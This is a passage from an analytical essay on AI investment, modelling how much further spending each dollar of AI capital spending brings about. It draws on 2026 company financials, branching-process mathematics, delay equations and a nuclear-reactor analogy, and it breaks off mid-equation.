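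This source of funding is running short. Fitzgerald's total for the four companies' free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. In the latest quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow. Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet's capital spending was 121 per cent of the cash from its operations, and the company sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of stock. Oracle borrowed $43 billion in its 2026 financial year, according to Gibson (2026) in *Big Tech debt-driven AI race tests investor confindence*. If spending keeps growing faster than the older businesses do, the difference has to come from AI revenue or from investors and lenders who expect it.

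AI developers already depend on such expectations. OpenAI's revenue roughly tripled each year between 2023 and 2025, but Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion. Revenue covered 38 per cent of costs. These figures come from accounts that reached the public through a journalist, not from a regulatory filing. OpenAI paid close to half of the $34 billion to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute.

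According to Sacra, Anthropic's operations used $2 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2025 and generated $6.6 billion in the same months of 2026. The company has raised far more from investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the total at $141 billion, of which $131 billion was still on hand. In *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, Anthropic proposed to sell another 801 million shares at $70 to $78 each, worth roughly $60 billion in total. Cash that Anthropic holds becomes AI investment, and so a successor of earlier spending, only when the company spends it.

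Anthropic has, however, committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About half is due before 2031 and most of the rest by 2045. Sacra lists only $13.8 billion of revenue that customers have contracted for but Anthropic has not yet booked, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that the customers can leave at any time. Anthropic therefore depends on customers it does not yet have to pay for the data centres it orders today.

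### A rough multiplier from Google Cloud

Google's cloud business is suitable for estimating the revenue from capital spending because Alphabet reports the unit's profit separately. Google Cloud's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 103 per cent higher than a year before, a gain of $15.6 billion a quarter, or about $62 billion a year. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts Alphabet's capital spending in 2025 at $91 billion. If that spending caused the whole gain, each dollar now earns about 68 cents of revenue a year.

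Google Cloud's operating profit rose by $7.5 billion a quarter, about half of the extra revenue. Suppose that half is available for reinvestment, and that Alphabet puts all of it into more AI. Each dollar then leads to 34 cents of new investment a year. With no attracted capital (x = 0), the multiplier depends on how long the equipment goes on earning at this rate:

| Years of earning at the present rate | m |
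|---|---|
| 2 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 1.37 |
| 6 | 2.05 |

Alphabet says its servers generally have a useful life of six years, while Wachter and Wachter assume four. But a chip that still works after six years may have stopped earning much long before then if newer chips do the same job more cheaply. Changing only the assumed useful life moves the estimate from well below 1 up to 2.

The other assumptions are just as uncertain. If half of the revenue gain had nothing to do with the 2025 spending, every figure in the table would halve. Alphabet also spent some of the $91 billion on search and its own AI products, whose earnings the calculation leaves out. But some of Google Cloud's customers are AI companies paying with their investors' money, and that revenue would not count for the industry as a whole.

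### Suppliers that finance their customers

AI companies raise some of their capital from the companies that sell them compute. Amazon, one of Anthropic's main suppliers, committed a further $25 billion of equity to it in April 2026, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. Google also invests in Anthropic and supplies it under a hosting contract worth at least $121 billion. Nvidia invests in companies that buy its chips, though its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has questioned how investments of a few per cent could matter to the whole system.

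Thogiti (2026), in *The Physics of Small Reinvestment*, a post on a personal blog, answers with a model of two reservoirs. N is the supplier's capacity to support its partners, for instance by investing in them or extending credit. P is the partners' capacity to buy compute. From one quarter to the next,

N(next) = (1 − δ)N + aP

P(next) = (1 − δ)P + brN.

Each reservoir loses a fraction δ every quarter to costs, competition and failures. The supplier puts a fraction r of its capacity into its partners, and each dollar of this support adds b dollars to what they can spend. Each dollar of partner capacity adds a dollars a quarter to the supplier's capacity. (These letters are unrelated to the a, b and r of the research loop.) In the long run both reservoirs change by the factor 1 − δ + √(abr) each quarter, so they grow if

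abr > δ².

The threshold is easier to understand by following one dollar. A dollar in the supplier's reservoir lasts 1/δ quarters on average and adds br to the partners' reservoir in each of them, which makes br/δ in total. Each dollar there also lasts 1/δ quarters and returns a/δ to the supplier. The round trip multiplies the original dollar by

(br/δ) × (a/δ) = abr/δ².

This is the reinvestment multiplier of the supplier loop, and it exceeds one exactly when abr exceeds δ².

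With r = 0.03 and δ = 0.1, the supplier passes on 3 per cent of its capacity each quarter, which adds up to 30 cents per dollar over the ten quarters that a dollar lasts on average. With a = 0.08, a dollar of partner capacity returns 80 cents to the supplier over its life. The multiplier m is then 0.3 × 0.8 × b = 0.24b. If a dollar of support adds exactly one dollar to what partners can spend, m is 0.24 and the loop fades quickly. If Nvidia's backing also leads banks and other investors to contribute another $3.50 for each dollar of support, b is 4.5 and m is 1.08, so the loop grows even though the reinvestment rate is still 3 per cent.

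In Thogiti's equations, if a is larger than δ, each dollar that leaves the partners' reservoir creates more than a dollar for the supplier, which cannot happen with real cash. Keeping both a and r at or below δ rules this out, and the loop can then grow only if b is above one. So a supplier's support for its customers can create growth only if it brings in money from elsewhere, rather than just sending their own money back to them.

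In the same example, a small rise in δ, from 0.10 to 0.11, lowers m from 1.08 to 0.89. Thogiti also considers a minimum capacity below which partners lose all access to finance, so that a mild setback can turn into a collapse. He gives no estimates of a, b or δ for real companies. The algebra is enough to refute the claim that 3 per cent must be harmless, but not to show whether Nvidia's investments have much effect.

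### What the scale of spending implies

Wachter and Wachter work backwards from investment to the gains that would justify it. Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle was about $150 billion in both 2022 and 2023, then rose to $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. Wachter and Wachter use a forecast of $755 billion for 2026 and their own estimate of $1,090 billion for 2027. They treat the increase as a response to a single jump in the AI sector's productivity before 2024.

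The key assumption is that the last dollar invested has a net present value of zero, which means that its future returns, discounted at the rate investors require, just cover its cost. Each extra dollar of capital earns less than the one before, so a company keeps investing until it reaches this point. In the model, the amount of capital a company wants is proportional to productivity, so it doubles if productivity doubles. The growth of the capital stock therefore measures how much more productive managers think AI capital has become.

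The calculation starts with the old capital stock. AI equipment is assumed to lose a quarter of its value each year. If companies were only replacing worn-out equipment in 2022, their spending of $155 billion implies a stock of 155/0.25 = $620 billion. Now let productivity rise by a factor E. Between 2024 and 2027 companies have to

- replace the worn-out part of the old stock, which costs $155 billion;
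- expand the stock from 620 to 620E, which costs 620(E − 1);
- replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the three remaining years, which costs 465E.

Setting the total equal to the $2,452 billion of actual and projected spending gives

155 + 620(E − 1) + 465E = 2,452,

so E is about 2.7. With a smaller gain in productivity, the last dollars would earn less than they cost.

The gain depends heavily on the starting point, and the same equation gives nearly five if only half of the 2022 spending was for AI. Wachter and Wachter's estimates for single companies range from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. Newer spending plans have little effect. The October guidance for four of the five companies is $30–50 billion above the forecast for 2026, but the gain remains about 2.7.

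Wachter and Wachter say this is the gain managers expect, and the actual gain may be different. They give the example of the late 1990s, when telecoms companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers turned out to need. Competing companies may also overinvest because each expects to win a share of the market that they cannot all win.

### From zero net present value to m near one

The assumption of zero net present value suggests a reason for m to be close to one. If investors fund the most promising projects first and stop at the one that only just covers its cost, the last dollar spent returns one dollar after discounting. This does not establish that each dollar of AI investment leads to another dollar of AI investment.

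The conclusion does not follow, because net present value depends on what a project earns, whereas m also depends on where the owners put the money afterwards and on how rivals react. If investors require a 15 per cent return, as Wachter and Wachter assume, a project that pays out once, after three years, must return $1.15³ = $1.52 for each dollar invested to have a net present value of zero. Then m is 1.52 if the company reinvests everything in AI, 1 if it pays the 52 cents to its investors and reinvests the dollar, and 0.76 if it reinvests half of the total.

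In all of Wachter and Wachter's scenarios, companies invest until the last dollar breaks even in expectation. This assumption does little to restrict the growth of spending. Annual investment is an estimated $1,090 billion in 2027. In 2031 it settles at $441 billion if there are no further jumps in productivity, and at $3,192 billion if there are two.

Limits to growth are a better argument for a multiplier m near one. When m is above one, spending grows, which makes chips more expensive and uses up the best projects, so m falls. When m is below one, spending shrinks until only the better projects remain, so m rises. Without outside funding, spending can hold steady only if m is one.

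But this argument applies to the average multiplier. Suppose that I units of investment lead to 10√I units in the next generation. At I = 100, the next generation is also 100, so the average multiplier is exactly one. But the marginal multiplier is only about a half, because one extra unit of investment adds about half a unit to the next generation. A windfall of ten units adds about five units to the next generation, 2.4 to the one after that, and almost nothing after a few more. With a marginal multiplier of 0.99, about three-quarters of the windfall would remain after thirty generations. Small disturbances last this long only if the marginal multiplier is also near one, which requires returns that hardly diminish as spending grows.

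AI investment has not settled at a steady level. If a generation took one year and there were no outside funding, growth of 84 per cent a year would mean an average multiplier of 1.84. If outside funding paid for 60 per cent of this year's spending, the same growth would mean a multiplier of 0.74.

Without some force that pulls the multiplier m towards one, a value near one would be a coincidence. Because m can take any positive value, the probability that it is exactly one is zero. If we knew only that m was between 0.5 and 2, and assumed that its logarithm was uniformly distributed over that range, the probability that m was between 0.95 and 1.05 would be 7 per cent. The evidence above supports a wide range that includes one, but it does not show that m is close to one.

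### Increasing returns or disappointment

Returns may rise with spending, because extra chips can both run more copies of a model and train a better one, as 80,000 Hours argues. Epoch AI turns this argument into a formula. Let T be the compute used for training and I the compute used for running copies. For a given model, output is proportional to I. More training makes each copy more efficient: ten times the training compute can achieve the same output with 10^c times less compute for running the model. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around one, with substantial uncertainty. Together these give

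output ∝ I × T^c.

A company that doubles its number of chips can double both I and T, which multiplies output by 2^(1 + c), or by four if c = 1. At constant prices, v would then double each time spending doubled. A loop that started just below one could therefore rise above one simply by growing, for instance through outside funding.

Epoch AI does not expect increasing returns to continue indefinitely. Training can replace the compute used to run a model only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude, and for any given task more training eventually stops helping. Until then, increasing returns could last for some number of doublings.

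Prices are the other difficulty, since selling four times as much usually means charging less. Revenue per dollar of compute rises only if the price falls by less than half when output quadruples. In elasticity terms, a one per cent price cut has to raise the quantity sold by more than two per cent. Anthropic's third quarter was slightly encouraging, since revenue rose by $5.4 billion despite the $600 million lost to price cuts and discounts. But better models and new customers contributed to that growth, so it can't be used to measure how much customers responded to lower prices.

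People doubt the returns on AI partly because spending is growing faster than sales. Alphabet's capital spending rose by 114 per cent in the year to the third quarter, while its total revenue rose by 25 per cent. Gibson reports that GlobalData, a research company, thinks 2027 could become a critical test of whether AI pays. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third, and its operating margin, excluding stock-based pay and donations, fell from 19 to 15 per cent.

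The same quarter also provided evidence against a general disappointment. Google Cloud's operating profit roughly tripled in a year to $11.1 billion. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's revenue was running at $80 billion a year by the end of October, up from $65 billion in July. However, a very profitable business can still have spent too much on its newest data centres, and it will take years of sales to find out whether it has.

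If investors change their minds and share prices fall, x can shrink before any customer buys less, because a company must sell a larger stake in itself to raise the same amount of money. On 15 October, South Korea's main share index fell by 7.6 per cent, with sharp losses at the memory-chip makers Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix. Gibson links the fall to persistent American inflation and to worries about whether AI investment can continue. Alphabet spent $9.1 billion more in the third quarter than its operations brought in. If investors became less willing to cover such a gap, Alphabet would have to draw on its savings or build less.

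## Survival, size and spread when the multiplier is near one

The evidence on AI spending is consistent with a multiplier m anywhere in a wide range around one. Even a company that knew its m exactly could not predict the fate of one research programme, because a programme that starts with a single project depends heavily on the luck of its first few successors. The simplest branching process, which Harris (1948) named the Galton–Watson process in *Branching Processes*, gives exact formulas for the effects of this luck. Its standard results require a finite variance σ², so they do not apply to programmes dominated by a few gigantic successes.

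### The average and the spread around it

Let Z_n be the number of projects in generation n of a programme that starts with one project. Each project funds m successors on average, so the expected value of Z_n is m^n.

Balister (2006), in *Branching Processes*, derives the variance in the same way, one generation at a time. If a generation has k projects, their independent luck gives the next generation a variance of kσ². Differences in size that already exist grow by the factor m, so their variance grows by m². Since k is m^(n−1) on average,

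Var(Z_n) = σ²m^(n−1) + m² Var(Z_(n−1)).

The variance starts at zero, because the programme certainly has one project at the beginning. Adding up the generations gives

Var(Z_n) = σ²m^(n−1)(1 + m + m² + … + m^(n−1)).

At m = 1, the expected number of projects stays at one, and the variance after n generations is nσ².

If each project funds zero, one or two successors with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, then σ² = 1/2. After 50 generations, the expected number of projects is still one, but the standard deviation is 5. Because a programme can't have fewer than zero projects, a spread this wide means that most programmes have none and a few have many.

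When m is above one, the average grows too, so the useful measure of spread is the standard deviation divided by the average. In the long run this ratio levels off at √(σ²/(m(m − 1))). If the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent rare events, its variance equals its mean and the ratio becomes 1/√(m − 1), which is 1 at m = 2 and about 4.5 at m = 1.05.

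Most of this spread arises early. At m = 1.05, half of the long-run relative variance comes from the first 14 generations. Later, a surviving programme has so many projects that good and bad luck largely cancel out, and it grows by close to 5 per cent per generation. Harris proved that the ratio of Z_n to its expected value converges to a random number. Two companies with the same multiplier can therefore end up with programmes of very different sizes, or reach the same size at very different dates, because of what happened to their first few projects.

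### The chance of survival

The probability of extinction comes from the generating function of the offspring distribution,

f(s) = p₀ + p₁s + p₂s² + p₃s³ + …

If each successor's line of projects dies out with probability s, then all the lines die out with probability f(s). The extinction probability q of the whole programme must therefore satisfy q = f(q).

One is always a solution, because the probabilities p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on add up to one. According to Athreya and Ney, Galton and Watson found this equation but failed to notice that it has a smaller solution when m is above one. That smaller solution is the probability of eventual extinction. The probability of extinction by generation n starts at zero, and applying f to it gives the probability for generation n + 1. It rises with each generation towards the smaller solution and never passes it.

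For example, suppose a project funds no successor with probability 0.2, one with probability 0.5 and two with probability 0.3, so that m = 1.1. The equation is then 0.2 + 0.5q + 0.3q² = q, and its solutions are 2/3 and 1. The chance that the programme has ended is 20 per cent after one generation, 31 per cent after two and 39 per cent after three, and it eventually approaches 67 per cent, even though the average project funds more than one successor.

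Just above m = 1, a simple approximation works for almost any offspring distribution. Let π be the probability of survival, so that π = 1 − f(1 − π). When π is small, expanding f around one gives

π ≈ mπ − σ²π²/2.

Dividing by π and rearranging,

π ≈ 2(m − 1)/σ².

*Haldane's asymptotics for Supercritical Branching Processes in an iid Random Environment* (Boenkost and Kersting, 2021) traces this formula to J. B. S. Haldane's work in genetics on whether a new beneficial mutation survives in a large population. While few individuals carry the mutation, its copies multiply like a slightly supercritical branching process, and most such mutations die out by chance before they can spread.

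With Poisson offspring and m = 1.05, the approximation gives a survival probability of 0.1/1.05 = 0.095. The exact probability, which solves π = 1 − e^(−1.05π), is 0.094. The approximation gets worse as m rises further above one. At m = 1.5 it gives 0.67 instead of 0.58, and at m = 2 it gives 1 instead of 0.80.

A start-up whose projects each lead to 1.05 further projects on average (m = 1.05) has a 91 per cent chance of eventually running out of projects, if it starts with one and gets no outside funding. Raising m to 1.10, a change that would be very hard to measure, almost doubles its chance of survival, from 9 to 18 per cent.

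The variance matters as much as m − 1. In a start-up that backs long shots, one project in twenty might fund 21 successors and the rest none. Its multiplier is also 1.05, but σ² is about 21, so its chance of survival is only 0.5 per cent. An investor who cared only about the expected number of future projects would be indifferent between the two start-ups.

Starting with several projects makes survival much more likely. If each project's line dies out with probability q, independently of the others, all k lines die out with probability q^k. At m = 1.05 with Poisson offspring, seven initial projects give the programme an even chance of survival, and 50 give it more than 99 per cent. A large company can therefore keep a research programme going through a run of failures that would have ended a start-up with the same multiplier.

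### Survivors at the critical point

At m = 1 every programme eventually dies out, and two classical theorems describe how long this takes and how large the surviving programmes are. *Conceptual Proofs of L logL Criteria for Mean Behavior of Branching Processes* (Lyons, Pemantle and Peres, 2004) gives short proofs of both.

By Kolmogorov's estimate, the probability that a programme is still alive in generation n is approximately 2/(nσ²) for large n. (Athreya and Ney's survey mistakenly prints the reciprocal of the constant.) By Yaglom's limit law, the sizes of the surviving programmes follow an exponential distribution with an average of about nσ²/2. The survival probability times this average is one, because the expected number of projects never changes.

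For the projects with σ² = 1/2, the exact figures are:

| Generation | Chance of being alive | Kolmogorov's estimate | Average number of projects if alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 40% | 3.9 |
| 100 | 3.7% | 4% | 27 |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 252 |

Most lines die out, and the few that survive are large. The survivors also vary widely in size. Under the exponential distribution, about 14 per cent of them have more than twice the average number of projects, and about 10 per cent have less than a tenth of the average.

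Every critical programme ends, but Kolmogorov's estimate implies that the expected lifetime is infinite, because a few programmes last so long. The expected lifetime is the sum of the probabilities of being alive in each generation, and the sum of 2/(nσ²) over all n is infinite. With m below one, the expected lifetime is at most 1/(1 − m) generations.

Lyons and colleagues base their proofs on a way of sampling family trees that also explains why success stories are misleading. Suppose someone picks a project at random from all those alive in generation n, across a very large number of programmes, and traces its ancestors. A project with two successors is twice as likely to be among those ancestors as a project with one, and a project with none cannot be among them. The ancestors therefore have k successors with probability kp_k/m instead of p_k. In the example, half of them funded one successor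 and half funded two, for an average of 1.5, although the true multiplier is 1.

An estimate of m based on the history of a successful AI product is biased upward, however accurate the history is. The bias does not shrink as the history gets longer, because it affects every generation. An unbiased estimate has to include the projects that led nowhere, which companies have less reason to write about.

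Surviving programmes can also be misleading below the critical point. At m = 0.95 with Poisson offspring, the probability that a programme is still alive falls, eventually by 5 per cent per generation, but the sizes of the survivors settle into a fixed distribution with an average of about 11 projects. From the inside, a surviving programme looks like a stable research group, and its managers cannot tell from its average size that m is below one.

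### How many projects in all

A funder may care more about the total number of projects a programme produces, T, than about how many it has at any one time. T includes the first project. When m is below one, the average of T is E = 1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m).

The variance V has two parts. The successors' own programmes vary, which contributes mV. The number of successors also varies, and each one is worth E projects, which contributes σ²E². So V = mV + σ²E², and therefore

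V = σ²/(1 − m)³.

As m approaches one, the variance grows much faster than the average. The figures for Poisson offspring are:

| m | Average total | Median total | Standard deviation | Average total if m were 0.005 higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 5.1 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 2 | 87 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2 | 995 | 200 |

The median programme size is the same in every row. Raising m from 0.80 to 0.99 makes the average programme twenty times larger, but the typical programme still stops after one or two projects. At m = 0.99, only about 7 per cent of programmes produce more than the average of 100 projects. The last column shows that an error of 0.005 in m barely changes the expected total at m = 0.80 but doubles it at m = 0.99.

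Past results would be a poor guide to the average number of projects per programme. If a funder had backed a hundred independent programmes with m = 0.99 and averaged their project counts, that average would have a standard deviation of about 100, as large as the true mean it estimates.

At m = 1 the total number of projects follows a power law. With Poisson offspring, the probability that a programme produces at least n projects is roughly 0.8/√n for large n, so quadrupling n halves this probability. It is about 8 per cent for a hundred projects and 0.8 per cent for ten thousand. The average total is infinite, even though every programme is finite.

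For m slightly below one, the power law holds up to totals of roughly 2σ²/(1 − m)², and the probabilities fall exponentially beyond that. This limit is about 40 projects at m = 0.80, about 760 at m = 0.95 and about 20,000 at m = 0.99. A long run of slightly better luck than average is enough to produce a very large total, even if no single project funds unusually many successors. In the Poisson case with m near one, fewer than one project in a thousand funds six or more.

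### Steady outside funding

So far, each programme has been funded only by what its own projects bring in. Now suppose a foundation pays for one new project in every generation, whatever happened to the earlier ones, and m = 0.95 with Poisson offspring. *Branching Processes I*, a set of lecture notes, gives the long-run average size as the number of new arrivals per generation divided by 1 − m, which here is 1/0.05 = 20 projects.

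Such a programme can last forever, because if it runs out of projects, the next grant restarts it. Lyons and colleagues include Heathcote's 1966 theorem that a subcritical process with steady immigration settles into a stable distribution as long as very large batches of arrivals are rare enough.

The programme can also look very healthy. The stable distribution has a variance of σ² × 20/(1 − m²) = 195, so the standard deviation is 14, and the programme might easily have 6 projects in one period and 34 in another. These swings are slow because a deviation from the mean shrinks on average by 5 per cent per generation, so half of it is left after about 14 generations. The programme could triple in size over many generations through luck alone, and its managers could easily conclude, wrongly, that it had become self-sustaining.

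The weakness shows only when the grant stops. From twenty projects, the expected number falls to twelve after ten generations, and after 25 generations there is an even chance that the programme has disappeared. The decline is slow enough that the managers could attribute it to bad luck for several generations.

Real grants are irregular. *Functional limit theorems for Galton--Watson processes with inhomogeneous immigration* (2026) argues that it is realistic to let the number of immigrants, here the newly funded projects, depend on the generation and on earlier immigration. If the multiplier is m, a project funded k generations ago has m^k descendants today on average, so the expected size of a programme is a weighted sum of all past grants. At m = 0.95, a grant from 14 generations ago still counts about half as much as one from today. A programme's present size can therefore reflect its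 past funding more than its current prospects.

At m = 1, steady outside funding adds the same amount to the expected number of projects each generation, so that number grows linearly without limit. *A note on asymptotic behavior of critical Galton-Watson processes with immigration* (2021) treats this case, whose limit for large sizes and long times is a squared Bessel process. This limit process keeps returning to zero if outside funding starts fewer than σ²/2 projects per generation, and never does if funding starts more. A programme whose expected size keeps growing can therefore still collapse repeatedly if its outside funding is too low for the riskiness of its projects.

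Above m = 1, outside funding gives a programme more attempts at starting a line of projects that survives. At m = 1.05, each new project has a 9.4 per cent chance of doing so, so the foundation needs about eleven attempts on average to get one surviving line. Once such a line has started, the programme no longer needs the grant, but nobody would know this at the time because a line that will survive looks much like one that won't at first.

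### Large programmes and Feller's diffusion

When a programme has hundreds of projects, a continuous approximation is easier to use than counting single projects. The mathematician William Feller first wrote down this approximation in 1939. *Feller's Contributions to Mathematical Biology* (Baake and Wakolbinger, 2015) explains how it arises from a nearly critical process.

Start with N projects and let m = 1 + α/N, so that the multiplier is closer to one for larger programmes. Measure the size X in multiples of N and time in units of N generations. Over one unit of time, reinvestment multiplies the expected size by about e^α. When α is zero, luck over the same period adds σ² to the variance of X. Neither effect vanishes as N grows, and in the limit X follows the equation

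dX = αX dt + σ√X dB.

The first term is the average growth, which is proportional to the size of the programme. The second is random variation, driven by B, which is Brownian motion, the standard model of continuous random movement. This variation grows only with the square root of the size because the projects are independent, so their good and bad results partly cancel.

A programme that starts with 100 projects, m = 1.01 and σ² = 1 has α = 1. After 100 generations, its expected size is 2.7 times its initial size, with a standard deviation of 2.2 times the initial size. It has a 14 per cent chance of dying out at some point. Without the random term, the equation would give the same growth, but smoothly and with no chance of extinction.

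Feller thought it paradoxical that a population with positive average growth could die out in the random model when it cannot in the deterministic one. Baake and Wakolbinger explain that the two models are limits of different kinds. The deterministic equation is right if m stays fixed at 1.05 while the number of projects goes to infinity, because random variation becomes negligible compared with growth. If m instead gets closer to one as the number of projects rises, random variation remains significant relative to growth.

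A simple rule follows. A programme with k projects and m slightly above one dies out with probability of about

e^(−2k(m − 1)/σ²).

Bad luck is therefore a serious danger to programmes with fewer than roughly σ²/(m − 1) projects. With σ² = 1, that is ten projects at m = 1.10, a hundred at m = 1.01 and a thousand at m = 1.001. The size a programme needs for protection grows without limit as m approaches one. This protection depends entirely on the projects being independent, because losses from a credit squeeze that hits all of a company's projects at once do not cancel out.

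Feller also considered populations whose members compete, so that growth per individual falls as the population rises, and showed that their expected size stays below the deterministic prediction. A company with a limited supply of good ideas is closer to this case. Suppose a programme with n projects grows by an average of n(0.2 − 0.001n) projects per generation. With 100 projects, it gains 10. If chance has instead left it with 50 or 150, with equal probability, it gains 7.5 in both cases, because competition slows growth at 150 projects and 50 projects are too few to make up the difference.

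## How delays between spending and returns change the pace

The multiplier m measures how much money comes back, but not how soon. The feedback delay, which is the time between an investment and the further investment it brings about, changes how fast the loop grows or fades without affecting which of the two happens. At m = 1.1, AI investment doubles in about seven generations, which takes under four years if each generation lasts six months and almost fifteen if each lasts two years.

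### From generations to years

Let B(t) be the rate of new AI investment at time t. A dollar brings about m further dollars on average, spread over time, and g(u) describes what share of them arrives after a delay of u years. With no outside funding, all of today's investment descends from past investment:

B(t) = m × ∫ g(u) B(t − u) du.

To find the long-run growth rate λ, substitute B(t) = e^(λt) and divide both sides by e^(λt). This gives

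m × E[e^(−λD)] = 1,

where D is the delay of a randomly chosen returning dollar and E denotes the average. Demographers know this as the Euler–Lotka equation and use it to calculate a population's growth rate from the ages at which people have children. In financial terms, λ is the discount rate at which the successors of one dollar are worth exactly one dollar.

At λ = 0 nothing is discounted, so the left-hand side equals m. For it to equal one, λ must be positive if m is above one and negative if m is below one. The threshold is therefore at m = 1 whatever the delays are.

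If every dollar returns after exactly D years, investment grows at the exponential rate λ = ln m / D and doubles every D × ln 2 / ln m years.

| m | Delay of half a year | Delay of two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | halves every 3.3 years | halves every 13.2 years |
| 1.05 | doubles every 7.1 years | doubles every 28.4 years |
| 1.1 | doubles every 3.6 years | doubles every 14.5 years |
| 1.5 | doubles every 0.9 years | doubles every 3.4 years |

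Near the threshold, only the average delay matters, and the growth rate λ is approximately (m − 1) divided by that average. Suppose half of the returning money takes six months and the other half takes three and a half years, an average of two years. At m = 1.1, the doubling time is 14.1 years, almost the same as with a fixed two-year delay. At m = 2, it is 1.5 years, compared with 2.0 for the fixed delay, because in a fast-growing loop the early returns multiply several times before the late ones arrive.

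The equation also gives the multiplier for a known growth rate. Assuming no outside funding, the 84 per cent annual growth in the four largest technology companies' capital spending implies m = 1.84 if the delay is one year, 1.36 if it is six months and 3.39 if it is two years.

Delays also affect how much growth the rough multiplier for Google Cloud implies. Each dollar of capital spending led to 34 cents of new investment a year, and six years of such earnings gave m = 2.05. If the earnings start one year after the spending, λ is 0.19, or growth of 21 per cent a year. Even if they started at once and never stopped, growth could not exceed 41 per cent a year. Alphabet's capital spending rose by 114 per cent, so on these assumptions most of the increase must have come from sources other than reinvested cloud profits.

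### When some returns take decades

A research result may be put to use within months or only after several decades. Suppose the probability that a returning dollar takes longer than t years falls like t^(−α) for large t. If the tail index α is below one, the average delay is infinite, and the approximation (m − 1) / (average delay) for the growth rate fails.

In a loop that grows at rate λ, dollars with a delay much longer than 1/λ count for almost nothing, and their share of the total is proportional to λ^α. For small λ this gives

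E[e^(−λD)] ≈ 1 − Cλ^α,

where C is a constant that depends on the distribution. Setting m times this average equal to one gives, for m just above one,

λ ≈ ((m − 1)/C)^(1/α).

When α = 1/2, the growth rate is proportional to (m − 1)², so halving the distance to the threshold, m − 1, cuts the growth rate to a quarter. With ordinary delays, the same change would only halve it.

The next table compares a fixed two-year delay with a heavy-tailed delay whose median is also two years (a Lévy distribution, which has α = 1/2).

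| m | Doubling time, fixed delay | Doubling time, heavy-tailed delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 years | 2.6 years |
| 1.2 | 7.6 years | 38 years |
| 1.1 | 14.5 years | 139 years |
| 1.05 | 28 years | 530 years |

Slow returns hardly affect the pace of growth far above the threshold, but close to it they make growth too slow to matter in practice. An infinite average delay is an idealisation, because companies don't wait centuries for returns. If returns due after more than thirty years never arrive, the multiplier in the m = 1.1 row falls to 0.95 and the loop fades. Adding up only the first thirty years of returns would also give 0.95, even if the rest were still to come.

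### A fast loop and a slow loop together

AI research can lead to more research in at least two ways. Better software can free up computing power for it within months, while better products can earn money for new data centres, which takes years. To put both in one equation, we can count a unit of investment as a dollar's worth of AI research, whether new money pays for it or better software frees up the computing power.

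Suppose the fast loop has a delay of three months and the slow loop a delay of three years and a multiplier of 0.3. With a fast multiplier of F, the growth rate satisfies

F × e^(−0.25λ) + 0.3 × e^(−3λ) = 1.

| Fast multiplier F | Total multiplier m | Doubling time | Share of new investment from the slow loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.0 | no growth | 30% |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 6.7 years | 22% |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 3.0 years | 15% |
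| 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.8 years | 9% |
| 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.2 years | 5% |

Between F = 0.8 and F = 1.1, the total multiplier rises by only 27 per cent, but growth becomes almost six times as fast. At F = 0.8, each dollar from the slow loop starts a short chain of fast returns that adds up to 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 dollars, including the first, and then stops. Those five dollars return 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 dollars through the slow loop about four years after the first dollar, so the slow loop determines the pace of growth. At F = 1.1, the fast loop can sustain growth without the slow loop. If new data centres stopped paying for further research, the doubling time would lengthen from 1.2 to 1.8 years. At F = 0.8, research would instead halve about every nine months.

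All these inputs are invented. The calculation also assumes that the fast multiplier stays constant, although software improvements on a fixed stock of chips may quickly become harder to find.

### Prompt and delayed neutrons

Nuclear reactors depend on the same combination of fast and slow returns. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases most of its neutrons, called prompt neutrons, almost immediately. According to Yudkowsky, the other 0.6 per cent are delayed because they come from short-lived fission products that break down later. The delays range from a fraction of a second to about a minute and average about 13 seconds.

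In Chicago Pile-1, Fermi's reactor, k was 1.0006 with all neutrons included but only 0.9946 for prompt neutrons alone. The reaction would have died out without the delayed neutrons, so it could grow only as fast as they arrived, and it took two minutes to double. Yudkowsky notes that a pile with k = 1.0006 for prompt neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second.

The delay equation approximately reproduces the difference. Doubling at k = 1.0006 takes about 1,155 generations, so a doubling time of a tenth of a second without delayed neutrons implies a prompt generation time of roughly 0.0001 seconds. Only 0.6 per cent of neutrons are delayed, but they raise the average delay to about 0.08 seconds, nearly a thousand times the prompt generation time. With modern figures for the delays, the full equation gives a doubling time of a little over a minute.

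The slow growth gave Fermi's team time to watch the instruments and shut the pile down while its output was only half a watt, according to the Nuclear Museum. But the margin was narrow. At k = 1.007, prompt neutrons alone would have kept the reaction going, and it would have doubled in less than a tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky calls an AI "prompt critical" if it can reinvest its gains on short timescales without first building new chip factories. In the two-loop example, this corresponds to a fast multiplier above one. The change in pace would be much less abrupt than in a reactor, because the slow loop in the example takes only twelve times as long as the fast one, while a delayed neutron takes over a hundred thousand times as long as a prompt one. But the slow loop could still hide how close the fast loop was to sustaining itself.

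### Delay in the research loop

Burtsev builds a delay into a model of the research loop. Capability, x, measures how far the cost of a fixed set of research tasks has fallen, on a logarithmic scale, so a steady rise in x is already exponential improvement. The speed of progress is

dx/dt = r × f(x) × e^Φ.

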